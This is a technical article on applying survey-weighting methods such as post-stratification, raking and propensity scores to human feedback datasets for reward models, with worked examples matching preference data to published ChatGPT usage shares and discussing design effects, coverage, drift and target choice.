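# Reweighting Human Feedback Data to Match the Prompts a Model Will Face

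## How human feedback is collected and how survey weights work

Chatbot developers train and test their models partly on human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's responses to prompts. The mix of prompts in a human feedback dataset seldom matches the mix that the finished model will face. For example, programmers may have written nearly half of the prompts, while most later users want help with a letter or advice about a rash. The people who judge the responses may also differ from the users in age, country or education.

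Survey statisticians have long corrected this sort of mismatch by giving each record a weight, a number that makes it count for more or less than one record. Barratt, Angeris and Boyd (2020) give a simple example in *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting*. Women make up 70% of a dataset but only half of the population of interest, so the analyst counts each woman for less and each man for more until the weighted shares are equal. Reweighting human feedback means doing the same with prompts, users or raters. The target mix is the set of shares that the weighted data should reproduce. It usually comes from deployment traffic, the prompts that a released model receives.

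Calculating the weights is easy, but judging whether reweighting will help is harder. That depends on how the feedback records were produced, because a weight can change only some parts of them.

### From a comparison to a reward model

In the basic task, a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other is a vague remark about light and the atmosphere "and stuff". The labeller picks the first, and the record holds the prompt, both responses and the labeller's choice.

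*Preference Data*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, describes comparisons made by professional labellers, who follow detailed instructions from a data vendor's client, and by ordinary users, to whom products such as ChatGPT sometimes show two answers. Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, lets them declare a tie. Anthropic's early labellers used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so allows no tie, and the company reduced their grades to a win or loss for training. Many products collect only a thumbs up or down on a single response. A response that wins a comparison may still be wrong, because it was only judged better than the alternatives shown.

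Human feedback data is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller vendor contract at about $500,000, and a typical contract delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. Much of the appeal of weights is that a team that later finds it bought too many programming prompts can't cheaply collect the data again.

The usual consumer of these records is a reward model: a model, normally a language model with one extra output, that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, developers borrow a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

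$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising, over all records, the average of the Bradley-Terry loss

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss for each record depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response scores one point higher, the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the training step pushes the two scores towards the labeller's order. Because the total loss is an average over records, a kind of prompt that fills 40% of the dataset supplies 40% of the terms, whatever its share of real use.

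Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the separate reward model and applies a loss of the same form to the language model's own probabilities (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*).

### Which part of a record a prompt weight can change

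Kim and colleagues split the making of a record into stages. Someone draws a prompt from a distribution $\mu$, a language model $\pi$ writes two responses to it, and a judge makes a choice $c$ with a probability that depends on the prompt and on both responses. The probability of the whole record is the product

$$P(x,y_1,y_2,c)=\mu(x)\;\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)\;p(c\mid x,y_1,y_2).$$

Prompt reweighting gives each record a weight that depends only on its prompt, $w(x)=\mu_{\text{target}}(x)/\mu_{\text{data}}(x)$. This is an importance weight, the probability of a record under the target distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. Multiplying the product above by this weight replaces $\mu_{\text{data}}$ with $\mu_{\text{target}}$ and leaves the other factors unchanged. Prompt weights can make a dataset with 15% writing prompts behave like one with 30%, but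 the responses to those prompts still come from whichever model wrote them, perhaps two generations ago, and the choices still come from the same labellers.

Three kinds of mismatch correspond to the three factors: prompt shift, response shift, and label shift. In label shift, different judges would choose differently between the same two responses. Researchers can separate these shifts in experiments. For prompt shift, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) describes training on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles, with the same labellers judging both. For response shift, the prompts stayed the same and newer models wrote the responses.

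Response shift may well be the more damaging of the two. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, found that reward models lost accuracy on both unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses, and were more sensitive to the responses. The models they tested are now old, but there is a theoretical reason to expect the problem to last. A reward model reduces pairwise choices to one score per response, and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the best-fitting scores depend on the distribution of the training data even when that data is unlimited. Weighting the prompts does not change which responses the labellers saw.

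Label shift requires weights on raters, because reweighting prompts does not change who did the rating. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the choice probability with respect to a population of evaluators, so it is effectively an average over people, and weights on raters can change that average. Raters are often demographically unusual. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024), which urges AI researchers to learn from survey methodology, reports that 22% of the workers who labelled data for OpenAI's InstructGPT were Filipino and another 22% were Bangladeshi.

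Outside controlled experiments, the shifts occur together. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on labels from a smaller model and tested them across datasets about the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. A reward model that did well on held-out comparisons from HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset, lost much of its accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Prompts, response styles and labelling rules can all differ between such datasets. Prompt weights could recover only the accuracy lost to differences in prompts, and the total drop does not show how much that is.

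### Three ways to build the weights

Every method needs auxiliary variables, which are traits the analyst knows for each record and for the target, such as task type or prompt language. Records with the same values on all these variables form a cell.

Post-stratification weights each cell by its target share divided by its share of the data. With $t_h$ for the target share of cell $h$ and $d_h$ for its data share, every record in the cell gets

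$$w_h=\frac{t_h}{d_h}.$$

If writing makes up 15% of the data and 30% of the target, each writing record counts twice. A weighted average of some outcome $y$ then reduces to the cell averages $\bar y_h$, combined in the target's proportions:

$$\bar y_w=\frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}=\sum_h t_h\,\bar y_h.$$

A record's survey weight depends on who else is in the dataset, so Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, warns against reading it as a trait of the record, even though it may be stored like any other column. Seven CBS polls in the last week of the 1988 US presidential campaign had the same design and target population, but the weighting factor for men relative to women ranged from 1.10 to 1.27 because the ratio of men to women varied by chance from sample to sample.

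Post-stratification requires the target share of every cell, and each added variable multiplies the number of cells. Ten task types, twenty languages and five groups of users make a thousand cells, so a dataset of 10,000 comparisons would average ten records in each. The target's owner often publishes only margins, which are the shares for each auxiliary variable separately, such as 30% writing prompts or 50% English.

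Raking adjusts the weights to match the first margin, then the second, which slightly disturbs the first, and repeats until all the margins match. Take 100 records, of which 70 are in English and 30 are writing prompts, with the rest programming prompts, and a target that is 50% English and 60% writing. The first step multiplies the weights of English records by 50/70 and the others by 50/30. Writing now has 31% of the weight, so the second step multiplies the weights of writing records by 60/31 and programming records by 40/69. This lowers English to 48.4%, which the next round corrects, and the weights soon settle. Barratt and colleagues show that raking, when it starts from equal weights, produces the most even set of weights that matches the margins.

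What raking cannot supply is information about how the traits combine. In this constructed case the true target is one where people who write in other languages hardly ever ask for code:

| Cell | Data | After raking | True target |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, programming | 50% | 21.3% | 35% |
| English, writing | 20% | 28.7% | 15% |
| Other languages, programming | 20% | 18.7% | 5% |
| Other languages, writing | 10% | 31.3% | 45% |

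Both margins match perfectly, but every cell is off by about 14 points. Raking kept the association between language and task that was already in the data. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) likewise warns that raked demographic margins can be correct while errors in the interactions remain.

The damage can also be slight. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) reports raking a file of AI-generated personas on three traits. Raking reduced the distance between the file's joint distribution and the reference from 0.0181 to 0.0073, where distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in cell shares. However, the file was already close to its reference before raking.

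The third approach estimates weights with a model, which helps when there are many traits or when some are continuous, such as the length of a prompt. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, the paper behind Meta's open-source weighting package, describe a common version. The analyst stacks the dataset on top of a sample from the target and fits a logistic regression that predicts, from the traits $X$, the probability $p$ that a record belongs to the dataset:

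$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta^{T}X,\qquad w=\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The probability $p$ is the propensity score. A record with a trait that is rare in the data and common in the target gets a low $p$ and a large weight. By Bayes' rule, $(1-p)/p$ equals the importance weight up to a constant set by the two sample sizes, so a propensity weight is an estimated density ratio. On simple cells, the propensity weight agrees with post-stratification. If 10,000 records contain 1,000 requests for advice and 10,000 target prompts contain 3,500, then $p$ is 1,000/4,500 and the weight is 3.5, the same as the post-stratification weight of 35% divided by 10%. With many traits, the estimates become erratic and a few records can receive enormous weights. Sarig and colleagues shrink the regression's coefficients to limit this, and their package can also trim large weights.

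Choosing the target is part of defining the question. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which uses post-stratification to estimate how much of the web machines have written, makes this point about web pages, and it also holds for chatbots. The target for a chatbot could be shares of messages, of conversations or of users. A few heavy users can send most of the programming messages, so the same comparisons would give different answers under each target.

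### Coverage and selection within cells

All of these methods depend on two conditions. The first is coverage, which survey statisticians call positivity. Every kind of prompt in the target must also occur in the data. If a cell has a target share above zero but a data share of zero, the weight $t_h/d_h$ is undefined, and the analyst can use another cell in its place only by assumption. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey about North America that reached only people in the United States. Knowing more about those respondents would probably not show the analyst how Canadians would answer.

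Post-stratification exposes an empty cell because computing its weight means dividing by zero, but raking can run without any sign in its output that a cell is empty. If the raking example above had no programming prompts in other languages, the weights could still match both margins exactly, with 40% on English programming, 10% on English writing and 50% on writing in other languages.

The second condition is that there is no selection within cells. The records present in a cell must not differ from the missing ones in what the analyst wants to measure. Statisticians call this condition missingness at random, ignorability or exchangeability. Gelman puts it more plainly, saying that the data within each cell should behave like a simple random sample. If the programming cell holds short textbook exercises but deployment traffic consists of long debugging sessions, the cell's preferences can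 be wrong even when its share of the data is exactly right.

Eckman and colleagues describe how this arises with labellers. A keen cyclist who resents cars in bike lanes is more likely to agree to label photographs of possible violations, and also more likely to see a violation where others see none. The same attitude affects both the decision to take part and the label. Weights can correct for this only if the dataset records that attitude, and few datasets do.

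The *Literary Digest* poll of 1936 broke both conditions. The magazine polled ten million people, drawn from its readers, telephone lists and club memberships, and received about 2.4 million replies. It predicted a decisive win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 62% of the vote. Poorer voters were underrepresented on the lists, which is a failure of coverage or close to one. But Sarig and colleagues cite research that attributes most of the error to who replied, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to return the card. Weighting the replies by income would have left that bias in place within each income group.

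A line of algebra shows what selection within cells does to a weighted average. If $m_h$ is the true target average in cell $h$ and $m_h^{\text{data}}$ is the average among the kind of records that the dataset catches, then the bias is

$$\sum_h t_h\,\big(m_h^{\text{data}}-m_h\big).$$

Weighting removes the error in the shares but not the error inside each cell, which is now multiplied by the target share $t_h$ instead of the data share $d_h$. Suppose a cell has 10% of the data and 35% of the target, and its records overstate the outcome by 10 points. It adds 1 point of bias to the overall average without weights and 3.5 points with them. Weighting can therefore make an estimate worse. Mercer (2017), in *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling*, a talk by a methodologist at the Pew Research Center, cites a comparison of 17 online survey samples in which 12 had larger errors after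 weighting. He advises that the choice of auxiliary variables probably matters more than anything else, and that demographics are probably not enough.

### What weights cost in precision

Weighting makes an estimate noisier even when both conditions hold, because an average that relies heavily on a few records varies more than one that uses all of them equally. The design effect measures this loss of precision as the ratio of the estimate's variance to the variance it would have with a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. Neither the design effect nor the effective sample size accounts for bias.

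The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out a formula for the part of the design effect that comes from unequal weights, and for post-stratified data it takes only a few steps to derive. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook on household surveys, follow a similar route. Assume that the records are independent and that the outcome has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every cell. A cell with $n_h=n\,d_h$ records has an average with variance $\sigma^2/n_h$. The weighted average multiplies that cell average by $t_h$, which multiplies its variance by $t_h^2$. Adding up the cells gives

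$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y_w)=\sum_h t_h^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,d_h}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_h\frac{t_h^2}{d_h}.$$

A simple random sample of $n$ records from the target would have variance $\sigma^2/n$, if the cell averages are also about equal. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

$$D=\sum_h\frac{t_h^2}{d_h},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{D}.$$

Kish's general formula, $D=n\sum_i w_i^2\big/\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2$, gives the same number, because weights of $t_h/d_h$ sum to $n$ and their squares sum to $n\sum_h t_h^2/d_h$. $D$ is 1 when the data match the target and greater than 1 otherwise. Kalton and colleagues apply it to a country with 80% of its people in one region and 20% in another, where a survey interviews 1,000 people in each. The design effect is 0.64/0.5 + 0.04/0.5 = 1.36, so the 2,000 interviews have an effective sample size of 1,471.

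Human feedback can stray much further from its target than that. Suppose a team has 10,000 comparisons of four kinds, and has also noted how often the labeller chose the longer response. The figures are invented:

| Prompt type | Data share | Target share | Weight | Target² ÷ data | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 40% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.025 | 70% |
| Factual questions | 35% | 25% | 0.71 | 0.179 | 60% |
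| Writing | 15% | 30% | 2.00 | 0.600 | 50% |
| Everyday advice | 10% | 35% | 3.50 | 1.225 | 40% |

The fifth column sums to about 2.03, which is the design effect. The effective sample size is therefore 10,000/2.03, or about 4,930, so weighting loses about half of the information. Advice accounts for 60% of the design effect because its 1,000 records must represent more than a third of the target.

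Weighting is still worthwhile for this team. In the unweighted data, the longer response wins 60.5% of comparisons, with a standard error of about half a point. The weighted figure is 51%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. Weighting therefore adds a little noise but removes an error of nearly ten points, assuming that the cells themselves are sound. Discarding records until the rest matched the target would add more noise, because the 1,000 advice records would limit the matched set to 2,857 records.

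The formula also helps decide what to collect next. Another 1,000 comparisons about everyday advice would raise the effective sample size from 4,930 to about 7,060, while the same number about programming would raise it by 12.

Its assumptions may not hold, however. Here the variances and averages differ slightly between cells, so the exact design effect is 1.97 instead of 2.03, which hardly matters. Dependence between records is a bigger worry for human feedback, since one labeller may make hundreds of choices and one prompt may yield several comparisons. Kish's weighting formula doesn't account for either. The weights themselves are also uncertain when the analyst estimates them. Gelman begins, "Survey weighting is a mess," referring to standard errors among other things. In a simulation he reports, based on a survey of New Yorkers, the true standard error of one estimate was 2.2 points.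 The formula for a simple random sample gave 1.2, while a method that repeated the whole weighting procedure on parts of the data gave 2.1.

### Estimating an average and training a model

Everything so far concerns an average, such as the share of comparisons that one model wins or the mean rating of a response, and the theory of weights is solid for that purpose. For example, *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses automatic scores to divide a pool of test items into strata, has people label some strata more heavily than others, and weights the average of the human labels in each stratum by that stratum's share of the pool. This gives an unbiased estimate of the average preference over the whole pool, however uneven the labelling was.

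Training has a different aim. Eckman and colleagues draw the contrast with surveys: a survey uses answers to estimate a share of the population, whereas a developer wants the model to learn patterns that predict labels on cases nobody has labelled. They suggest that survey weights might help there too, but as something for future work to test. The mechanics are simple enough. The weight goes in front of each record's loss,

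$$L_w=-\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{c,i})-r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big),$$

or the developer redraws the records with probabilities in proportion to their weights. If the prompt mix is the only thing that differs between data and target, and the analyst knows the true ratio, the weighted loss equals on average the loss that the model would have on the target. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) traces this argument to a paper by Shimodaira in 2000 and adds that the weighted fit can be unstable when data are limited.

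Using weights to get an unbiased estimate of the loss can change the trained model, though it does not always. Suppose a reward model's only input is which response is longer, and it learns a single bonus $b$ for length. On the invented data above, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest where $\sigma(b)$ equals the share of comparisons that the longer response wins. Weighting lowers that share from 60.5% to 51%, and the bonus from 0.43 to 0.04. Because the model uses the same bonus for all four prompt types, the weights determine how much each type influences it.

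If the model has a separate length bonus for each prompt type, it learns the same bonuses with or without the weights: 0.85 for programming, 0.41 for factual questions, zero for writing and −0.41 for advice. This is because multiplying every loss for a prompt type by the same number does not change which bonus minimizes the loss for that type. The weights still correct the estimated average over the target, from 60.5% to 51%. Only training experiments can settle how close a large neural network comes to this second case.

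## Weighting a preference dataset to ChatGPT's published usage

The earlier example with 10,000 comparisons used invented shares, but real ones are available. OpenAI publishes monthly figures on what people ask ChatGPT, and researchers have published the task mix of several preference datasets. Computing the weights takes a few minutes once the two sets of categories match, but the published categories differ, and this mismatch causes a good part of the error.

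### What people ask ChatGPT

OpenAI calls its usage data Signals. Version 3.0 appeared in October 2026 and draws on a million requests a month from adults with consumer accounts, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). A language model gives each request one of about two dozen labels, which OpenAI groups into seven topics. The labelling instructions come from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues.

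| Topic | Examples of what it includes | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | How-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | Editing, letters, translation, summaries, fiction | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help | Programming, mathematics, data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Multimedia | Making or interpreting images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
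| Seeking information, self-expression, other | Facts, products, recipes, small talk, role play | 24.3% | 37.1% |

The last row combines three topics, and its share is what remains after subtracting the other rows. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, puts seeking information at about one message in five, roughly the same share as writing. The calculations below use 21%, which leaves 16.1% for self-expression and everything else.

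### What preference datasets contain

The most natural candidate for the preference data is compar:IA, a French government site where the public can compare models (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). A visitor types any prompt, reads two unlabelled answers and votes for one. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. Because visitors are unpaid and choose their own prompts, the data should resemble ordinary use more closely than a vendor's batches do.

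The preference dataset's published breakdown is by subject, with natural science and technology at 17.7% of the labels, education at 14.3%, and business at 10.1%. OpenAI classifies ChatGPT usage by task, and no rule converts subject shares into task shares. For example, a request to polish a letter to a hospital and a question about vaccines could both fall under health, but OpenAI would put the first under writing and the second under seeking information.

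Subjects can be compared with other subjects, however. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in panel in the United States, and health is the main subject of one in ten. The corresponding category in compar:IA has 3.2% of the labels, which suggests a weight of about three for health prompts. But the counts imply about 823,000 labels for 600,000 prompts, so some prompts must have several, and the 26,303 health labels would be 4.4% of the prompts. The site's language breakdown covers only about 401,000 records. If those are the records that received subject labels, health is in 6.6% of them and the weight falls to 1.5. The weight for health could therefore be off by a factor of two because it is unclear how many prompts were labeled. These shares also describe prompts, whereas a reward model would train on the votes, which may have a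 different mix of subjects.

Health also illustrates selection within cells. Before publication, Termignon and colleagues remove every conversation in which a language model detects personal data, about 5% of the total. That filter probably removes a larger share of conversations from people describing their own symptoms than from people asking how vaccines work.

Language is a bigger obstacle. Only 8.55% of compar:IA's records are in English and 89% are in French, so the dataset suits a French product far better than a global one. Just under half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use English, judging by OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). If English made up 45% of the target, each English record would need a weight of 5.3, and the design effect would be at least 2.7 before any correction for subject.

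In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort the prompts of several datasets commonly used for DPO into twelve task types. Information seeking was the most common type in every dataset, at 51% of HelpSteer, 49% of UltraFeedback, 38% of TuluDPO and 37% of ORPO. Mathematics makes up 29% of ORPO, while mathematics, programming and data analysis together make up 4.6% of ChatGPT requests. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each make up only 2–6% of every dataset.

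### Matching the categories

HelpSteer is the best of these for a trial calculation because people rated its responses. Djuhera and colleagues describe its prompts as spread fairly evenly across the types other than information seeking. Dividing the remaining 49% equally among those eleven types gives each about 4.5%. The resulting weights are illustrative because the equal split is an assumption.

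| Common class | HelpSteer task types | ChatGPT topics |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Information seeking | Seeking information |
| Guidance and ideas | Advice, planning, brainstorming | Practical guidance |
| Writing | Editing, creative writing | Writing |
| Technical | Coding, mathematics, data analysis, reasoning | Technical help |
| Conversation and other | Role play, other | Self-expression, other |

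Multimedia has no row because HelpSteer contains only text, so 8.8% of the target fails the coverage condition. The remaining topics' shares have to be divided by 0.912 to add up to 100%, and the weighted data can then represent only ChatGPT's text requests.

The first two rows are less straightforward than they look. OpenAI's labelling instructions, reprinted in its guide to the data, give "How do black holes work?" as an example of tutoring, which belongs to practical guidance, and "What is regenerative agriculture?" as an example of specific information, which belongs to seeking information. In HelpSteer both would almost certainly count as information seeking, since Djuhera and colleagues include requests for detailed explanations in that type. The 2025 paper put tutoring at 10.2% of all messages. If that still holds, moving it to information seeking changes two of the five target shares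 by 11 points each.

| Common class | Data share | Target, matched by name | Weight | Target, tutoring moved | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 51% | 23% | 0.45 | 34% | 0.67 |
| Guidance and ideas | 13% | 31% | 2.38 | 20% | 1.54 |
| Writing | 9% | 23% | 2.56 | 23% | 2.56 |
| Technical | 18% | 5% | 0.28 | 5% | 0.28 |
| Conversation and other | 9% | 18% | 2.00 | 18% | 2.00 |

Kish's formula gives a design effect of 1.80 when the topics are matched by name and 1.50 when tutoring is counted as information. For 10,000 comparisons, the effective sample size is about 5,540 with the first match and 6,680 with the second. The second match is better but still imperfect, because OpenAI counts "Summarize the Book of Matthew" as writing, while Djuhera and colleagues count some summaries as information seeking.

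The assumption of an even spread matters about as much. If editing and creative writing made up 6% of HelpSteer instead of 9%, with the difference going to technical prompts, the weight for writing would rise to 3.8 and the design effect would rise from 1.50 to 1.79.

Using only five classes also makes the cost look low. Suppose an analyst splits a class with target share $t_1+t_2$ and data share $d_1+d_2$ into two parts. The split cannot lower the design effect, because

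$$\frac{(t_1+t_2)^2}{d_1+d_2}\;\le\;\frac{t_1^2}{d_1}+\frac{t_2^2}{d_2},$$

with equality only when both parts need the same weight. The finer classes may well remove more bias, but 1.50 is the least that weighting could cost under these shares, and weighting on language or user age as well would cost more.

A team that has the prompts themselves can avoid most of the matching. OpenAI publishes its labelling instructions in full, so the team can have a language model apply them to its own dataset and compare the shares label by label. The labels don't have to be correct if the same procedure mislabels the same kinds of prompt in the dataset and the target, because post-stratification only needs a trait whose share is known in both. The procedure does have to match, including the model that does the labelling. OpenAI's classifier also uses earlier messages in the conversation, which a dataset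 of single prompts doesn't have.

### How an error in the target reaches the estimate

Call the target share that the analyst uses $\hat t_h$, the true share $t_h$, and the average outcome in class $h$ $\bar y_h$. Even if the averages are perfect, the weighted estimate is wrong by

$$\sum_h(\hat t_h-t_h)\,\bar y_h .$$

The share errors add up to zero because both sets of shares add up to 100%. Adding the same number to every $\bar y_h$ therefore doesn't change the error in the estimate, which depends only on differences between the class averages. If those averages are all equal, errors in the target shares don't affect the estimate. Moving one percentage point of share to a class whose average is 20 points lower reduces the estimate by 0.2 points.

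Suppose the longer response wins, on average, at the rates invented for the earlier example, from 70% for programming down to 40% for advice, and at 45% for conversation. It then wins 57.0% of comparisons in the unweighted data. Weighting lowers this to 51.5% with tutoring moved and 49.3% with the topics matched by name. The standard error of the better version is about 0.6 points, so a disagreement about how to classify questions like "How do black holes work?" shifts the result by more than three standard errors, and no confidence interval computed from the comparisons would account for that shift.

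Survey statisticians have a standard treatment for one part of the problem. They call a target share that comes from another sample an estimated control total, and they add its uncertainty to the variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y_w)\approx\sum_h t_h^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n_h}+\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_h\hat t_h\,\bar y_h\Big).$$

The first term is the usual one, for the feedback data. In the second, the class averages are held fixed and the target shares vary. Leaving it out treats the target as exactly known and makes the standard error too small. If the shares come from $m$ independently sampled requests, the second term is

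$$\frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_h t_h\,\bar y_h^2-\bar y_w^2\Big),$$

which is the variance between classes divided by the size of the target sample.

With a million requests, this adds a standard error of less than 0.01 points, so it hardly matters for Signals. If a team estimated its own traffic by labelling 500 logged prompts by hand, this error would contribute 0.39 points and raise the total standard error from 0.61 to 0.73.

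OpenAI also adds random noise to its counts so that nobody can learn whether a particular message was in the sample, a technique called differential privacy. The amount of noise doesn't depend on the size of the count. An error of 100 messages would change a worldwide topic share by 0.01 points, but it could exceed the true count for one topic in one American state. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, notes that OpenAI publishes no share for any cell with 100 or fewer requests.

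Misclassification is a different kind of error, because a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Suppose a classifier recognises a fraction $s$ of the requests in a class and wrongly adds a fraction $f$ of all the others. A true share $t$ then appears as

$$r=s\,t+f\,(1-t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

Classifier errors affect the weights of small classes most. As a hypothetical example, if the classifier recognised 90% of technical requests and mislabelled 1% of the rest as technical, the reported 4.6% would correspond to a true share of 4.0%. If it mislabelled 2%, the true share would be 3.0%, and correcting for the errors would lower the class's weight by about a third. Analysts need this correction when they compare OpenAI's labels with labels made in some other way, but not when they run the same classifier on both datasets.

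### Traffic that the figures leave out

The million requests are a sample of consumer ChatGPT messages, which is narrower than a developer's whole traffic. OpenAI leaves out business accounts and Codex, its coding agent. It also excludes users under 18 and people who opted out of training on their data, as it explained when introducing the project (OpenAI, 2026). In *Signals individual data* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that business and technical uses are probably underrepresented.

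Suppose the published figures omit a fraction $\varphi$ of total traffic. If the published mix is $r_h$ and the missing traffic has the mix $u_h$, the true target share is $(1-\varphi)\,r_h+\varphi\,u_h$. For example, a developer's model might handle 20 technical requests through coding tools and business accounts for every 100 text requests that the published figures cover. The technical share of the target then rises from 5% to 21%, and the weight for technical prompts rises from 0.28 to 1.16. A developer who relied on the published figures would cut the influence of technical feedback by almost three quarters instead of raising it slightly. Correcting the target would also raise the estimated win rate for longer responses from 51.5% to 54.6%.

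The design effect in this case falls from 1.50 to 1.27 because HelpSteer resembles the wider traffic more than consumer chat. A low design effect does not show that the target is correct, since an analyst who chose the dataset's own mix as the target would get the minimum of 1.

Leaving out people who opted out creates a subtler gap, because the model still serves them. They may well ask more private questions, which would again mean selection within cells.

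### Drift

Between July 2024 and September 2026, writing's share of ChatGPT usage fell by more than a third and technical help's fell by two thirds. The next table weights the HelpSteer shares to each month's usage to show how an old target would change the weights. It matches topics by name and merges information with conversation, so that every target figure comes from the published shares. Both targets leave out multimedia.

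| Class | Data share | July 2024 target | Weight | September 2026 target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and ideas | 13% | 26.6% | 2.05 | 30.8% | 2.37 |
| Writing | 9% | 34.8% | 3.87 | 23.5% | 2.61 |
| Technical | 18% | 13.8% | 0.77 | 5.0% | 0.28 |
| Information, conversation and other | 60% | 24.8% | 0.41 | 40.7% | 0.68 |

The design effect is 2.10 for the older target and 1.63 for the newer one, giving effective sample sizes of about 4,770 and 6,120. Between the two targets, 20 percentage points of usage share moved from one class to another. If class averages range from 40% to 70%, as in the example above, using the older target instead of the newer one could change the estimate by up to six percentage points.

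Some of this drift comes from people changing what they do, and some comes from people leaving the population that OpenAI counts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that Codex is drawing technical work towards coding agents. A programmer who switches from ChatGPT to Codex lowers the published technical share, but a developer who makes models for both products still has that programmer as a user. The decline from 13.5% to 4.6% is therefore a poor guide to how much technical feedback that developer needs.

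New features can also change the mix within months. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia reached 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026, and 8.8% by September. A text-only preference dataset doesn't cover any of these requests, and their share of the target has grown from one in fifty to one in eleven.

Usage also varies by season. The Rutgers researchers found that questions about schoolwork climb in late August and fall by half over the winter break, so weights based on September would give tutoring more influence than weights based on late December. For a model that will be used all year, a twelve-month average is safer, though it reacts more slowly to real changes.

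Estimates of past usage can also change. The 2025 paper put non-work use at 53% of messages in June 2024. In version 3.0, Rijo reports, the figure for July 2024 is 48.4%, even though non-work use was growing at the time. Sampling error in datasets this large is around a tenth of a point, so the gap must come mostly from differences in which messages the researchers included or how they processed them. Because the two figures measure nearly the same thing, the gap between them is a more realistic guide to the uncertainty than the formula for estimated control totals.

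A developer also needs the mix of prompts that the model will face after release, not the mix at the time of labelling. Writing's share has fallen by about half a percentage point a month on average, so a year-old target would probably overstate it by around six points. The developer could extend the trend, but that is a forecast, like pollsters' guesses about who will vote. They could also compute the result under several plausible targets and see whether the conclusion changes. Some training methods guard against many target mixes at once.

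### Combinations of traits

Signals offers more than single margins, because OpenAI also releases some two-way tables, including topic by age group, topic by work use and topic by whether a user's first name is typically masculine or feminine. The age table gives the age mix within each topic, and multiplying it by the topic shares yields the full set of cells:

$$P(\text{topic},\text{age})=P(\text{topic})\,P(\text{age}\mid\text{topic}).$$

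An analyst can post-stratify on these cells directly, without raking. The difficulty is that most preference datasets lack the age of the person who wrote each prompt. Work use is more practical because OpenAI's instructions for recognising work-related requests are public, and a language model can apply them to old prompts.

Combinations with language are harder to estimate because the margins barely constrain them. Writing makes up 21.4% of requests. If 55% of messages were in languages other than English, non-English writing requests could make up anywhere from 0% of the total (if all writing requests were in English) to 21.4% (if none were). Raking would estimate this share from the dataset's own association between language and task, which there is little reason to trust when 89% of the records are French.

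Another problem is that the language figure counts users, whereas the topic shares count messages. OpenAI assigns each active user the language of most of their messages. Raking to both margins at once would therefore mix two populations. If English speakers send more messages per person than others do, message weights that match both margins could not describe ChatGPT's real traffic.

### Messages, users or harm

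Long-standing users get more influence if the target counts messages than if it counts users. OpenAI found that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. If half of all users were new and half had signed up six months earlier, the experienced half would send 60% of the messages. A target based on users would give each half equal influence, which might suit a company that cares about keeping new customers.

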